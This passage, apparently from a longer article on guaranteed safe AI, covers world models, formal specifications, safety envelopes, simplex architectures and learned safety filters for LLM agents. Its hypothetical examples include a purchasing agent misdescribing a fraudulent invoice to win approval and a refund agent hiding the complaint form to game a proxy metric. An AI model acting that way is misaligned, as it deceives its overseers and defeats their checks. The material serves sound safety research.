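Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and requiring a new verification before it may continue. Shorter periods don't improve the bound by themselves, because the bounds for ten periods of 100 steps multiply to the same 37 percent. They help if somebody uses the break to compare the model with what happened, and then corrects the model or stops the system.

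### Does the model have to be exact?

Some critics with a background in formal verification think that world models of this kind can't cover the threats that motivated the proposal. They argue that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code would not make its software fail. They had no proof about the landing itself, or even about a defective transistor in the computer. Self-driving cars also reach the road without a proof that they won't crash, despite enormous investment.

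The critics also consider the worst threats too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, perhaps for years. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. For misinformation, it isn't clear whom to model, since a chatbot's answer may end up in a political speech or a stranger's inbox.

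Even a perfect model would need a starting state. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a piece of brain tissue about one-millionth the size of a whole brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes.

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that a model must be sound but need not be exact. The reachability proof for the car uses only the fact that the car's position lies between 60 and 61 m. To show that the virus can't infect anyone, they similarly propose checking each protein it codes for against each protein on the surface of human cells. Each check would use a tiny patch of membrane to determine whether that pair could let the virus in. This method would reject some useful gene therapies, but it doesn't require simulating a body.

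The example shows that a sound model can be much easier to build than an exact one, but also that soundness is easily lost. The critics had pointed out that someone might insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA, which a model of how viruses get into cells doesn't cover. The model is sound only for the viral route, and anyone who makes a broader claim has to show that the list of routes to harm is complete.

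The two sides disagree less about modelling people than they seem to. The defenders concede that the approach suits fields with solid science behind them, such as power grids and supply chains, and that natural language is too open for it. The sceptics answer that this concession undermines the case for urgency. In their view, advocates rely on closed technical systems to argue that the method is feasible, but on powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. The sceptics also ask how anyone would build a sound over-approximation of human psychology that isn't vacuous, and they want to see a demonstration.

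One suggested answer is to limit information. If a task has a single correct solution, and the verifier can prove that it is the only one, an AI system can either give that solution or decline. Each use then conveys at most one bit of the system's own choosing. The model of psychology would be the assumption that nobody can be manipulated with fewer than N such bits. This assumption has the right form because N is a bound, like the pedestrian's top speed. But nobody knows a safe value for N, and the system could convey extra bits through the time it takes to answer. The refund agent would reach the limit quickly anyway, because a short email contains hundreds of bits.

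No demonstration for general LLM agents has appeared since. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, and concludes that no system gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. The sceptics' challenge is still unanswered for persuasion, though this doesn't prove that a sound and useful model of people is impossible.

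Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence, arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least states them openly. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down so that outsiders can dispute them, but a weaker one for proofs, because a proof from an assumption that nobody can check may give people too much confidence.

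### What a dangerous plan would imply

The paper also responds to the critics' point about complexity. In the most worrying scenarios, an AI system makes complicated plans and carries them out reliably, which would require it to predict the world well. The paper argues that if AI systems can become that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives this some support. It applies to agents that can pursue many different goals, such as steering their surroundings into a given state. If an agent's performance stays within a fixed margin of the best possible on a sufficiently diverse set of such goals, the agent must have learned an accurate predictive model, and that model can be recovered from its choices. For example, suppose an agent can choose between the goal that a door opens in at least seven of ten attempts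 and the goal that it opens in at most six. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so its choices across different thresholds reveal how often the door opens.

The original proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this assumption and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to compute a model of their environment.

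Still, even if a model exists, a verifier may not be able to use it. The recovery procedure assumes that the agent really pursues each goal it receives, and one can't take that for granted with a dangerous system. The recovered model might also be far too large for anyone to audit.

More importantly, planning requires less from a model than proving safety does. Someone who wants to defraud a company only has to predict one employee well enough, and can try another if the first becomes suspicious, while a safety proof has to cover every employee and every message. By the bound above, a model that is right 99 percent of the time per step gets a 20-step plan through without an error in 82 percent of attempts, which is enough for an attacker who can retry. Over 1,000 steps, that falls to 0.004 percent, which is far too low for a guarantee. So the argument counts against the claim that the world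 is too chaotic for anyone to predict anything useful, but it doesn't show that a model good enough for a proof is possible.

### Software as the middle case

Digital environments fall between the car and the customer in how well they can be modelled. When a program subtracts $40 from an account that holds $100, the new balance is exactly $60, so the model doesn't need a range of possible values. Permissions are also exact, because an agent either has the right to delete a file or it doesn't. People wrote these rules, so a modeller can copy them instead of estimating them, although bugs and later updates can make the copy wrong. Users, markets and the open internet don't follow a written set of rules that a modeller could copy.

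Dalrymple and colleagues propose applications across this whole range. For an AI system that translates code between programming languages, the world model lists the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A system for medical diagnosis would need a model of the human body.

The most regular part of an LLM agent's surroundings is often its own workflow. Developers commonly specify in advance which steps an agent can take and which steps can follow each one, and popular software kits store this plan as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts the graph from four such kits and checks it before the agent runs. Each node is a step, such as a language model call, a tool call, a branching point or a human approval. An arrow from one node to another means that the second step can follow the first.

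Six checks search the graph's structure for faults such as steps that lead nowhere and loops the agent can never leave. In one test case, an agent sorted incoming emails and drafted replies, but the developer had forgotten to connect the drafting step for normal mail to the sending step. An ordinary test catches this only if it includes a normal email. The tool finds it from the graph and prints the path that gets stuck.

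The optional coverage check for human approval shows how the method works. Suppose the refund agent reads a message, then sends small refunds straight to payment and large ones to a member of staff first. The tool deletes all approval steps from the graph and searches again from the start. It can still reach the payment step through the branch for small refunds, so it reports a path to payment that no person oversees. If it couldn't reach the step, every path to payment would include an approval. The standard check only tests whether the graph contains an approval step anywhere.

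The tool also handles rules about order, such as that a review must follow every draft. It turns the rule into a small state machine, with states such as "nothing pending", "waiting for a review" and "rule broken". Then it explores all combinations of a step in the graph and a state of the rule. This is a reachable-set computation like those for the car, except that the sets are short lists that a program can check in full. The largest search in the test collection visited 24 combinations. In one workflow, the tool found a path with a missing review that none of ten random runs had taken.

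Such rules still need careful reading. One sample policy is meant to ensure that somebody approves each new software release, but as written it requires the approval *after* the release. The rule also counts as broken only if a second release comes before the approval, so a single release that nobody ever approves would pass.

Xavier and colleagues tested the tool on 18 workflows they had written, most with about eight steps. Five had structural defects, and ten had no human approval step. The researchers deliberately included typical mistakes, so these numbers don't measure how common such defects are in practice. The structural checks are fast enough to be practical, taking about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps.

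The tool is this fast because its model contains so little detail. The language model appears only as something that may take any arrow leading out of its step in the graph. Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same nondeterminism for people. This nondeterminism makes the check sound relative to the graph, but it can also produce false alarms about paths the agent would never take. The researchers haven't measured how often that happens.

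The graph doesn't record a step's details. Refunds of $10 and $10,000 are the same node, so the check can't establish that large refunds take the branch with the approval. An approval step counts whether or not the employee reads the request. In one of the four software kits, the tool recognizes approval steps by the word "human" in their names, so it misses those with other names and might count a language-model step called "humanize reply" as an approval. Some kits also let an agent change the graph while the agent is running, and the result then no longer applies unless the tool checks the new graph.

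Graph checks depend on developers fixing the steps in advance. Dantas and colleagues found the same restriction elsewhere. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, 15 verify before execution, and most of those need a finite workflow specified beforehand.

A general-purpose agent with a browser, a command line and an email account doesn't have such a workflow. Its graph has one language-model step with arrows to every tool and back, so any action can follow any other. If the developers left out a tool for deleting the customer database, a check on this graph can confirm that it's missing. But any rule that one action must come before another fails the check, because the graph allows every order. The first result is also doubtful, because the agent may be able to delete the database from the command line, which the graph shows only as a single node called "run command".

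## Writing down what counts as safe

A model of the command line, however detailed, only predicts what each command does. The verifier also needs a specification of what counts as safe. That specification was easy to write for the braking car, because d > 0 was enough.

### Failure as a region of states

A sensor already measures d, so a monitor can tell immediately whether the car has violated the requirement d > 0. Nobody disputes that d ≤ 0 means a crash. Many control requirements have this form, such as a minimum altitude for a drone or a speed limit for a docking spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues say that writing such specifications is routine in controller design.

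"Do not harm the user" is harder to specify. Suppose a chatbot advises a customer to lock his savings away for two years. Whether this harms him depends on whether he loses his job next spring, which can't be determined from the state of the system when the chatbot sends the message. Even afterwards, people may disagree about whether he was harmed if he earned 2 percent but could have earned 5 percent elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a robust definition of harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, and that "harm" would still have contested borderline cases.

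They also consider a weaker rule, that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. This rule doesn't depend on what happens later, but a verifier would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network whose workings nobody can read. Rules such as "never lie" and "always follow instructions" pose similar problems.

### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications by the same principle they use to rank world models. The examples here are illustrations, and several are for an LLM agent that buys supplies for a company.

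| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | An agent that goes into use without any stated requirement |
| 1 | A pool of human judges assesses safety | Employees review a sample of the agent's purchases |
| 2 | Natural-language text that a black-box AI system interprets | "Buy nothing harmful", with a second language model as judge |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize | d > 0, or "no payment before approval" |
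| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some human concepts | "Never pay a suspicious supplier", where a network decides who is suspicious |
| 5 | A formal specification assembled from parts that an AI system wrote and people audited | Hundreds of purchasing rules that a language model drafted and lawyers checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | A formal definition of harm to a customer |
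| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Nobody has one |

Control practice uses level 3. An LLM agent with a narrow job can use it too, as long as its rules concern payments and permissions. A general-purpose agent would need something from levels 4 to 6, because its requirements include words like "harm" and "deceive", but safety doesn't require level 7.

At Level 4, the formula stays short because a network classifies suppliers as suspicious or not. A proof would then show only that the agent never pays a supplier the network classifies as suspicious. If the network misses one fraudulent supplier in fifty, the agent can pay that supplier without violating the specification.

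### A rule for a purchasing agent

A common way to write level 3 rules for agents is temporal logic, which is ordinary logic with extra operators for time. Dantas and colleagues found it in 13 of the 38 studies they reviewed, more than any other formal method. A formula describes a run, meaning a sequence of steps, and at each step certain basic facts are true or false. Let *pay* be true at a step where the agent makes a payment, and *approve* at a step where an employee approves one. The rules below use these operators:

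- ¬p means that p is false, and p → q means that if p is true, so is q.
- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- p W q means that p stays true until q becomes true, or to the end of the run if q never does.

"No payment before approval" then becomes

(¬pay) W approve.

The run "request, approve, pay" satisfies this formula, and the run "request, pay, approve" violates it at the second step. If nobody ever approves, the agent is never allowed to pay.

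The following run also satisfies the formula:

1. The agent asks an employee to approve $40 for printer paper.
2. The employee approves.
3. The agent pays the stationer $40.
4. The agent pays $9,000 to a fraudster who has emailed a fake invoice.

After the first approval, the formula doesn't restrict later payments. The obvious fix is to give each order i its own pair of facts, payᵢ and approveᵢ, and require (¬payᵢ) W approveᵢ for every order. Here approveᵢ means that an employee approved the exact amount and recipient of order i. The payment in step 4 now breaks the rule.

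But the agent could forward the fake invoice to the employee and describe it as an overdue bill from a regular supplier. The employee approves $9,000 for that account, the agent pays, and the repaired rule is still satisfied. To exclude this run, the specification would have to require that the agent's request was true and that the employee understood it, but the purchasing database doesn't record either of those things.

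An agent that never pays anybody satisfies both versions, but the electricity company eventually cuts off the power. Adding G(approveᵢ → F payᵢ), which requires every approval to be followed eventually by a payment, prevents this, but it also forces the agent to pay even if the employee withdraws the approval a minute later. Someone has to check each repair for such side effects.

### From plain language to formulas

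The people who know a company's purchasing policy usually can't write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate the policy for them. A translation is syntactically valid if a tool can read it and semantically correct if it means what the person meant.

For the purchasing rule, a model might write G(pay → F approve). This formula is valid, but it allows approval to come after payment, which is the same flaw as in the software-release policy in the Agentproof study. A verifier would therefore report no violation if an agent paid first and got approval afterwards.

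Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying LLM agents. Their main evidence comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct on one benchmark. PDDL describes a task to a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. One file lists the possible actions and their effects, and a second lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The models received the first file and an English description of the task, and had to write the second.

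The tasks were about stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. The test set contained about 16,000 of them. Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o, o1-mini and three sizes of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, and scored each answer in three ways. For GPT-4o the results were:

| Measure | What it requires | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Parseable | A program can read the file | 96.1% |
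| Solvable | A plan exists that reaches the stated goal | 94.4% |
| Correct | The file describes the same problem as the reference file | 24.8% |

An answer can pass the first two tests and fail the last. For example, block 2 stands on block 3, and the instruction is to turn the tower upside down. If the model writes "block 2 on block 3" as the goal, the file is readable and the planner solves it with an empty plan, because the goal already holds.

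The test for correctness turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. It adds goal facts that the file leaves out but that must hold anyway. Then it checks whether the objects in one graph can be paired with those in the other so that all the facts match. Differences in names or order therefore don't count as errors. Zuo and colleagues prove that the test accepts a file exactly when it describes an equivalent problem.

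The 34.2 percent belongs to the largest Gemma 2 model after extra training on the benchmark's own training tasks. The range therefore covers two models, only one of which had this training, and isn't a margin of error. The low scores are also partly due to a harmless mistake. The models often labelled objects with types, such as "block", although the action files for two of the three kinds of task didn't use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake. A simple program can catch these unnecessary labels, though not a goal that is the wrong way round.

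### How much the figure supports

Dantas and colleagues themselves rate the evidence for this figure as very weak. They searched six databases in late May 2026, screened 71 records and kept 38 studies. A single reviewer did the screening, so in September three of the authors ran the search again and independently screened the 37 records it returned. All three agreed on 32. The second search found only 13 of the original 38 studies, plus ten papers that all three considered eligible and that the first search should have found.

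The review grades its nine principal claims with GRADE, a scheme from medical research. Each claim starts at "High" and drops one level for each of four weaknesses: limitations of the studies, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. The translation figure has every weakness except conflicting results, which a single benchmark can hardly produce. It ends at "Very Low", the bottom grade, which means the true value is likely to be substantially different from the reported one. Six of the other eight claims have the same grade.

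The benchmark is very different from a company's safety policy. Its tasks describe goals to reach, not things to avoid, and the models date from 2024. *PDDLCoder* (2026) adds that Planetarium covers only three classical planning domains and always supplies the action file, so the models never have to describe how their world works.

For temporal logic, the review gives a higher confidence grade, "Moderate", to the claim that over 90 percent of translations are syntactically valid. It has no comparable figure for how many have the correct meaning, and reports only that no study has shown an error rate below 10 percent on open-ended tasks.

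Newer models do much better on an easier version of the planning task. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models from 2025 the action file and the list of objects, so the models only had to translate the goal. The models translated 92 to 96 percent of 90 goals correctly. Employees of the researchers' company, which uses planners to test video games, wrote the goals, and more than half of the goals came from people who had never used PDDL.

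Even this accuracy may not be enough for a whole policy. If errors are independent, the chance that every rule in a 20-rule policy is correct is between 0.92²⁰ and 0.96²⁰, or 19 to 44 percent.

Half of the goals in this test, 45 in all, couldn't be expressed with the given files, and the right answer was to decline. Each model still wrote a formula for two to four of them. An earlier prompt, which didn't list reasons why a goal might be impossible to express, had produced many more such errors. These errors matter for safety because "the customer must not come to harm" can't be expressed using a shop's database either. If a model translates it anyway, the verifier may prove the resulting formula, and the user may believe that the proof is about harm.

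Automatic checks can reject some bad translations. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) accept a file only if it is readable, fits the action file, has a valid plan and passes a second language model's comparison with the English text. If a file fails, the model that wrote it gets feedback and up to two more attempts. Accepted files still often differed from the reference files. This also happened with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, especially on tasks involving time or quantities. Some differences may be harmless, since two files can express the same task in different ways. But in use there is no reference file, so nobody would know which accepted files are wrong.

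### Narrow rules for each context

Defenders of guaranteed safe AI reply that nobody has to formalize harm in general. For each application, engineers can list states that the system must not enter and specify separately what it should achieve. The car has to reach its destination and keep d > 0, and engineers can state both requirements without referring to human values.

Specifying the whole system instead of its parts also helps. Nobody can write a formula that defines a pedestrian in terms of camera pixels, so it is hard to specify when a car's image recognition is correct. "The car doesn't touch a pedestrian" is much easier to specify because it concerns positions on the road. For driving, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority, plus a smaller core of rules that a backup system follows when the car leaves the scenarios it was designed for. They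 also list applications that need only simple specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that can't make certain pathogens.

A spending limit of $5,000 a month for the purchasing agent would work like the cap on refunds, with the payment software enforcing it. The company would then know the most it could lose in a month through the agent's payments, without needing a theory of harm.

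Rules like this work because the quantity in the rule is the harm itself. At d = 0 the car has hit the obstacle, and the $5,000 is money the company might lose. For many other harms, engineers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that usually goes along with the harm. Complaints are a natural proxy for bad treatment of customers, but a refund agent that has to keep complaints below 1 percent can do so either by treating customers well or by making the complaint form hard to find.

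Dalrymple and colleagues recognize that a proxy may track people's judgment of harm well in normal situations and still diverge from it when a system optimizes for the proxy, a problem known as Goodhart's law. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to constrain a system that is good at planning.

Under the same specification, an agent that plans better can be more likely to do harm because it searches more thoroughly. Suppose one in every 1,000 plans that satisfy the specification is harmful, and the harmful plans are the most profitable. An agent that picks a permitted plan at random does harm 0.1 percent of the time. If it compares 100 random permitted plans and takes the most profitable, the chance of picking a harmful one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. With 1,000 plans the chance is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is over 99.99 percent.

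Dalrymple and colleagues partly protect against this by requiring that a system can satisfy a safety specification completely, so the agent gains nothing by reducing complaints from 0.9 percent to zero. But the agent still has its task, and if that task is to cut costs, the cheapest plan that keeps complaints just under 1 percent may be the one with the hidden form.

A specification learned from people's decisions may not capture what they want. If an employee always approves the cheapest offer, and it always comes from the same supplier, we can't tell from her approvals whether she cares about the price or the supplier. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, most sources of data leave such ambiguities even with unlimited data.

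Narrow rules can give guarantees about money, permissions and positions, but not about harms the rules leave out. A capable agent under pressure to perform is more likely than a weak one to find plans that cause those harms.

### Rules that people can dispute

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety have to formalize their aims, if only as a score for training. People can dispute an explicit specification, just as they can an explicit world model. A purchasing manager who hears that the first formula means "no payment before the *first* approval" may notice the flaw without knowing any logic.

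Software can help the manager by finding runs that one version of a rule allows and the other forbids. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems for this. For the two versions of the approval rule, the software could show her "approve, pay" and "pay, approve", and she would only have to say which one she wants to forbid.

Some developers train language models on a constitution, a list of principles in ordinary language that people can also read and criticize. But Dantas and colleagues note that its principles may conflict and that nobody can prove the model complies with any of them. By contrast, an objection to a formula leads to a definite change in what the verifier checks.

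This benefit shrinks when a neural network defines a disputed word. A supplier who never gets an order can read the rule "never pay a suspicious supplier" and agree with it, but he can't learn from it why the network classifies him as suspicious.

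## The safety envelope and the fallback action

A specification defines which states count as failures, but a system can be certain to fail before it reaches one of those states. Suppose the braking car is 30 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. It satisfies d > 0, but it needs 40 m to stop, so it will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does.

Control engineers therefore work with a smaller set of states, the safety envelope, which contains only those from which some available course of action avoids failure from then on. For the car, these are the states with d > v²/(2b). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) calls the states between the envelope and the failure region inevitable collision states. For the car, they make up the last 2.5 m before the obstacle at 5 m/s and the last 40 m at 20 m/s.

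The car's fallback is full braking, which keeps it inside the envelope. As long as the fallback would still work, the main controller may do anything. An LLM agent would need a fallback as reliable as a brake.

### Checking ten times a second

The 40 m assume that the car starts braking at exactly the right moment. Suppose instead that a safety program checks the car every 0.1 seconds, and that between two checks the network may accelerate by up to 2 m/s². In the worst case the network does so immediately after a check:

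- In 0.1 seconds the car covers 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m.
- Its speed rises to 20 + 2 × 0.1 = 20.2 m/s.
- From that speed it needs 20.2²/(2 × 5) = 40.80 m to stop.

The sum is 42.81 m, so the program has to start braking at about 42.8 m instead of 40 m. (This leaves out the extra metre of margin.)

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the common shortcut of shrinking the envelope by the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the length of a time step. The car's spare distance, d − v²/(2b), can shrink at up to 20 × (1 + 2/5) = 28 m/s, which is 2.8 m over 0.1 seconds.

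Language models are much slower. Du and Chan treat a model's response time as a delay in the control loop, and a failed call as a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous setting. If nothing could intervene during a three-second response, the same calculation would give a switching distance of 137 m. With a fast program that can brake on its own between answers, the distance goes back down to 42.8 m.

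### The best outcome still available

The safety value function assigns each state a number that measures how much room is left. Let ℓ(x) be the margin to failure in state x, which for the car is the distance d. Then

V(x) = max over all courses of action of (min over all later times t of ℓ(xₜ)).

The inner part is the smallest margin during a run, and the outer part picks the course of action that makes that margin as large as possible. The car does best by braking fully, and it is closest to the obstacle when it stops, so V = d − v²/(2b). At 20 m/s, V is 20 m if the obstacle is 60 m away and −10 m if it is 30 m away. The envelope consists of the states where V is positive. The barrier certificate of the braking rule can be written in terms of V, as B = 1 − V.

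If the plant is partly unpredictable, V has to be the worst-case value. With brakes that may deliver only 4 m/s², V at 60 m falls from 20 m to 10 m.

For most machines nobody can write V as a formula, and computing it on a grid runs into the exponential growth in the number of states. Engineers often settle for a control barrier function. This is a function h that is zero or positive on a set of acceptable states and for which every state in the set has an available action with

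h′ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall, but only slowly when it is small, and not at all when it reaches zero. A barrier certificate belongs to one particular controller. A control barrier function only requires that a suitable action exists, and leaves the choice to a program that runs alongside the controller.

With h = d − v²/(2b) and α(h) = h/2, the condition for the car at 20 m/s is a ≥ 5 × (1 − h/40). It requires no braking when d is 80 m, 2.5 m/s² at 60 m, 4.5 m/s² at 44 m, and full braking at 40 m. A program that only switches to the fallback would go from no braking to full braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that such abrupt switching wears out machinery and is unpleasant for passengers.

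### A safety filter at work

The program that checked each of the network's proposed actions in the braking car was a safety filter. It passes an action if the action keeps the system inside the envelope and otherwise replaces it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, divide such a filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a replacement, and a rule for choosing between the two. Here is how a filter with a 0.1-second period would handle the car at 20 m/s:

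1. The obstacle is 42.5 m away, and the network proposes to hold its speed. The filter predicts that the obstacle will be 40.5 m away at the next check.
2. In that state V is 40.5 − 40 = 0.5 m. This is positive, so the filter passes the action.
3. At the next check the network again proposes to hold its speed. The predicted distance is now 38.5 m and V is −1.5 m, so the filter discards the proposal and brakes fully.
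4. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed is 19.5 m/s and the distance about 38.5 m. V is still 0.5 m, because full braking doesn't use up any spare distance.

If the network keeps proposing actions that would push V below zero, the filter keeps braking, and the car stops half a metre before the obstacle.

Each check starts from a state inside the envelope and ends with an action that keeps the car there, so the car never leaves it. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can replace the main controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof doesn't depend on the network.

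### A fallback that needs no advance proof

Control engineers have long built systems this way using the simplex architecture, in which a simple baseline controller backs up an advanced one and a decision module switches between them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) traces the design back 20 years. Engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance, while the advanced controller may contain errors or learn while running.

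Certifying a baseline controller is easy for a car that only has to brake, but hard for a group of aircraft on crossing paths. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove this requirement too. Their decision module always keeps a stored backup plan that it has already checked, and it repeats the following steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
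2. The baseline controller writes a plan that starts with this command and then tries to bring the system to safety.
3. The decision module uses the plant model to simulate the whole plan. If conditions are uncertain, it computes a reachable set instead.
4. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

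A bad baseline controller can make the system overcautious but not unsafe, because the decision module never discards a checked plan until it has another. The proof requires a checked plan at the start, a correct decision module and an accurate plant model. Each plan must also keep the system safe if the system repeats the plan's last command indefinitely.

Mehmood and colleagues tested black-box simplex on simulated F-16s that start on a circle and fly towards its centre. The baseline controller used neural networks from the ACAS Xu prototype, which nobody had proved safe for this purpose. In a test with three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other under the baseline controller alone. With black-box simplex and a required distance of 1,500 feet, no two came closer than 1,602 feet. Fifteen aircraft also stayed farther apart than required, by half a foot at the closest point. Their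 combined state has 240 variables, while no tool in the ARCH-COMP competition proved anything about a loop with more than 12.

The method can handle 240 variables because it simulates one plan from one known state instead of covering every possible starting state. But the aircraft simulation had no wind or sensor errors. With such uncertainty, the module needs reachable sets. Mehmood and colleagues computed these only for a simpler system of seven robots with 28 variables, which took about two milliseconds.

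Defenders of guaranteed safe AI cite this design when critics object that proofs don't reach far into the future. Verifiers would only have to prove that a simpler system could still take over after a powerful AI system's next action, rather than that the powerful system will behave well for years. This reduces the work, but it still requires a world model good enough to check the takeover plan, and a final state in which nothing can go wrong any more.

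### Learning the filter from outcomes

Pandya and colleagues have built such a filter for LLM agents. In October 2025 they argued that most guardrails judge an agent's text when they should judge its consequences, and that refusing to act, the usual response to danger, can itself cause an accident. They define the failure margin in terms of outcomes. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total, and for a driving agent, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge.

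The agent sees only text, not the true state of the world, so the filter assigns a safety value to the history of what the agent has read and done. Nobody can derive this value from physics, so Pandya and colleagues train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it by trial and error in a simulator. They use the scores that normally rank possible next words as estimates of each action's safety value. If the estimate for a proposed action is negative, the filter blocks the action and substitutes the one with the highest estimate. The same training therefore produces both the monitor and the recovery policy, and it took 66 hours on one graphics card for the driving task.

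#### Driving

In the first test, a car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two obstacles, and every half second the model chooses between left, straight and right. The car can't brake, so the only way to stay safe is to steer early enough. Pandya and colleagues first let the recovery policies drive by themselves:

| Recovery policy | Safe arrivals | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's true position instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
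| Trained to copy that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The new filter, which they call ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts about each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The policy in the first row had the best information available and still failed in 13 percent of runs, perhaps because some runs start in positions where no steering can prevent failure. The general models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

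ReGuard's monitoring is less impressive than its driving. The monitor approves 99 percent of the actions from which the recovery policy then succeeds, but it also approves 44 percent of those from which the policy then fails. Pandya and colleagues explain that the monitor overestimates ReGuard's ability to recover.

They then used ReGuard as a filter around three language models of increasing size. It raised the share of safe arrivals more than any other guardrail, although they had trained it only once. They also retrained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used text classifier, for this task. That version had the lowest failure rate, but only because it responded to danger by ending the simulation, which a real car moving at 10 m/s can't do.

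Giving the LlamaGuard monitor a recovery policy to call on barely helped, even when it was the policy that reached 81.9 percent on its own. The monitor had learned to recognize actions that lead to a crash in the next step, and by then the car was usually in an inevitable collision state.

#### Shopping and driver assistance

In the shopping test, the agent starts with up to ten items in a simulated online shop's cart and can remove at most five before checkout. It succeeds if the total is below $50. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5 percent). The untrained version of ReGuard's own model succeeded with five (62.5 percent), so the improvement was only two carts. A few lines of ordinary code that remove the most expensive items first would solve every solvable cart.

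In the third test, the model advises a driver, played by another language model, and can only influence the car through what it writes. One version of the driver has no special instructions. The other follows advice only if it sounds urgent and otherwise does something else. When ReGuard spoke up only in danger, the results were:

| Simulated driver | Safe arrivals, alone → with ReGuard | Failures, alone → with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
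|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% → 64.2% | 54.7% → 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 26.4% → 41.6% | 67.8% → 57.1% | 72.4% |

Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering choice into ReGuard's prompt, so this test measures whether ReGuard can persuade the driver, not whether it can work out the correct choice itself. Training helped less in a second set-up, where ReGuard gave advice at every step. Safe arrivals rose from 82.4 to 84.9 percent with the first driver and from 42.9 to 53.3 percent with the second.

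With the second driver, ReGuard stressed the danger and wrote its advice in capitals, which is appropriate in front of an obstacle. But the failure margin contains only distances, so training on it does not penalize a filter for exaggerating whenever exaggeration works.

#### What the training gives up

The car's value function, d − v²/(2b), follows from the plant model, so its sign is correct wherever the model is correct. A trained network only approximates the value function, and a wrong sign in a single situation allows a fatal action. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, though they mention statistical methods that could add one after training. For comparison, Hobbs and colleagues report that commercial aviation has to show safety for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours.

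The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows whether an action led to harm. Pandya and colleagues list this as a limitation because many areas where agents work have no such simulator.

Where good equations exist, one could combine the two approaches. The trained model would propose recovery plans, as the baseline controller does in black-box simplex, and a conventional program would check each plan before relying on it. This would work for the simulated car, whose motion follows a one-line formula, but for the driver who has to be persuaded, the program would need a model of how people respond to advice.

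### Barriers inside a language model

Other researchers apply barrier methods to the text itself as a language model generates it. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses learned barriers. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (October 2026), Singh, Singh and colleagues prove a result about a mathematical idealization of a transformer.

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. Singh and colleagues treat this list as the position of a moving point, and the depth in the network as time. Their state consists of the positions of all tokens in the sequence, rather than the text or the world. The control is a push on the first token, and a toxicity classifier scores the last one. The push affects the score indirectly, through the first token's influence on how the last one moves, much as braking affects the distance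 to the obstacle only through the speed.

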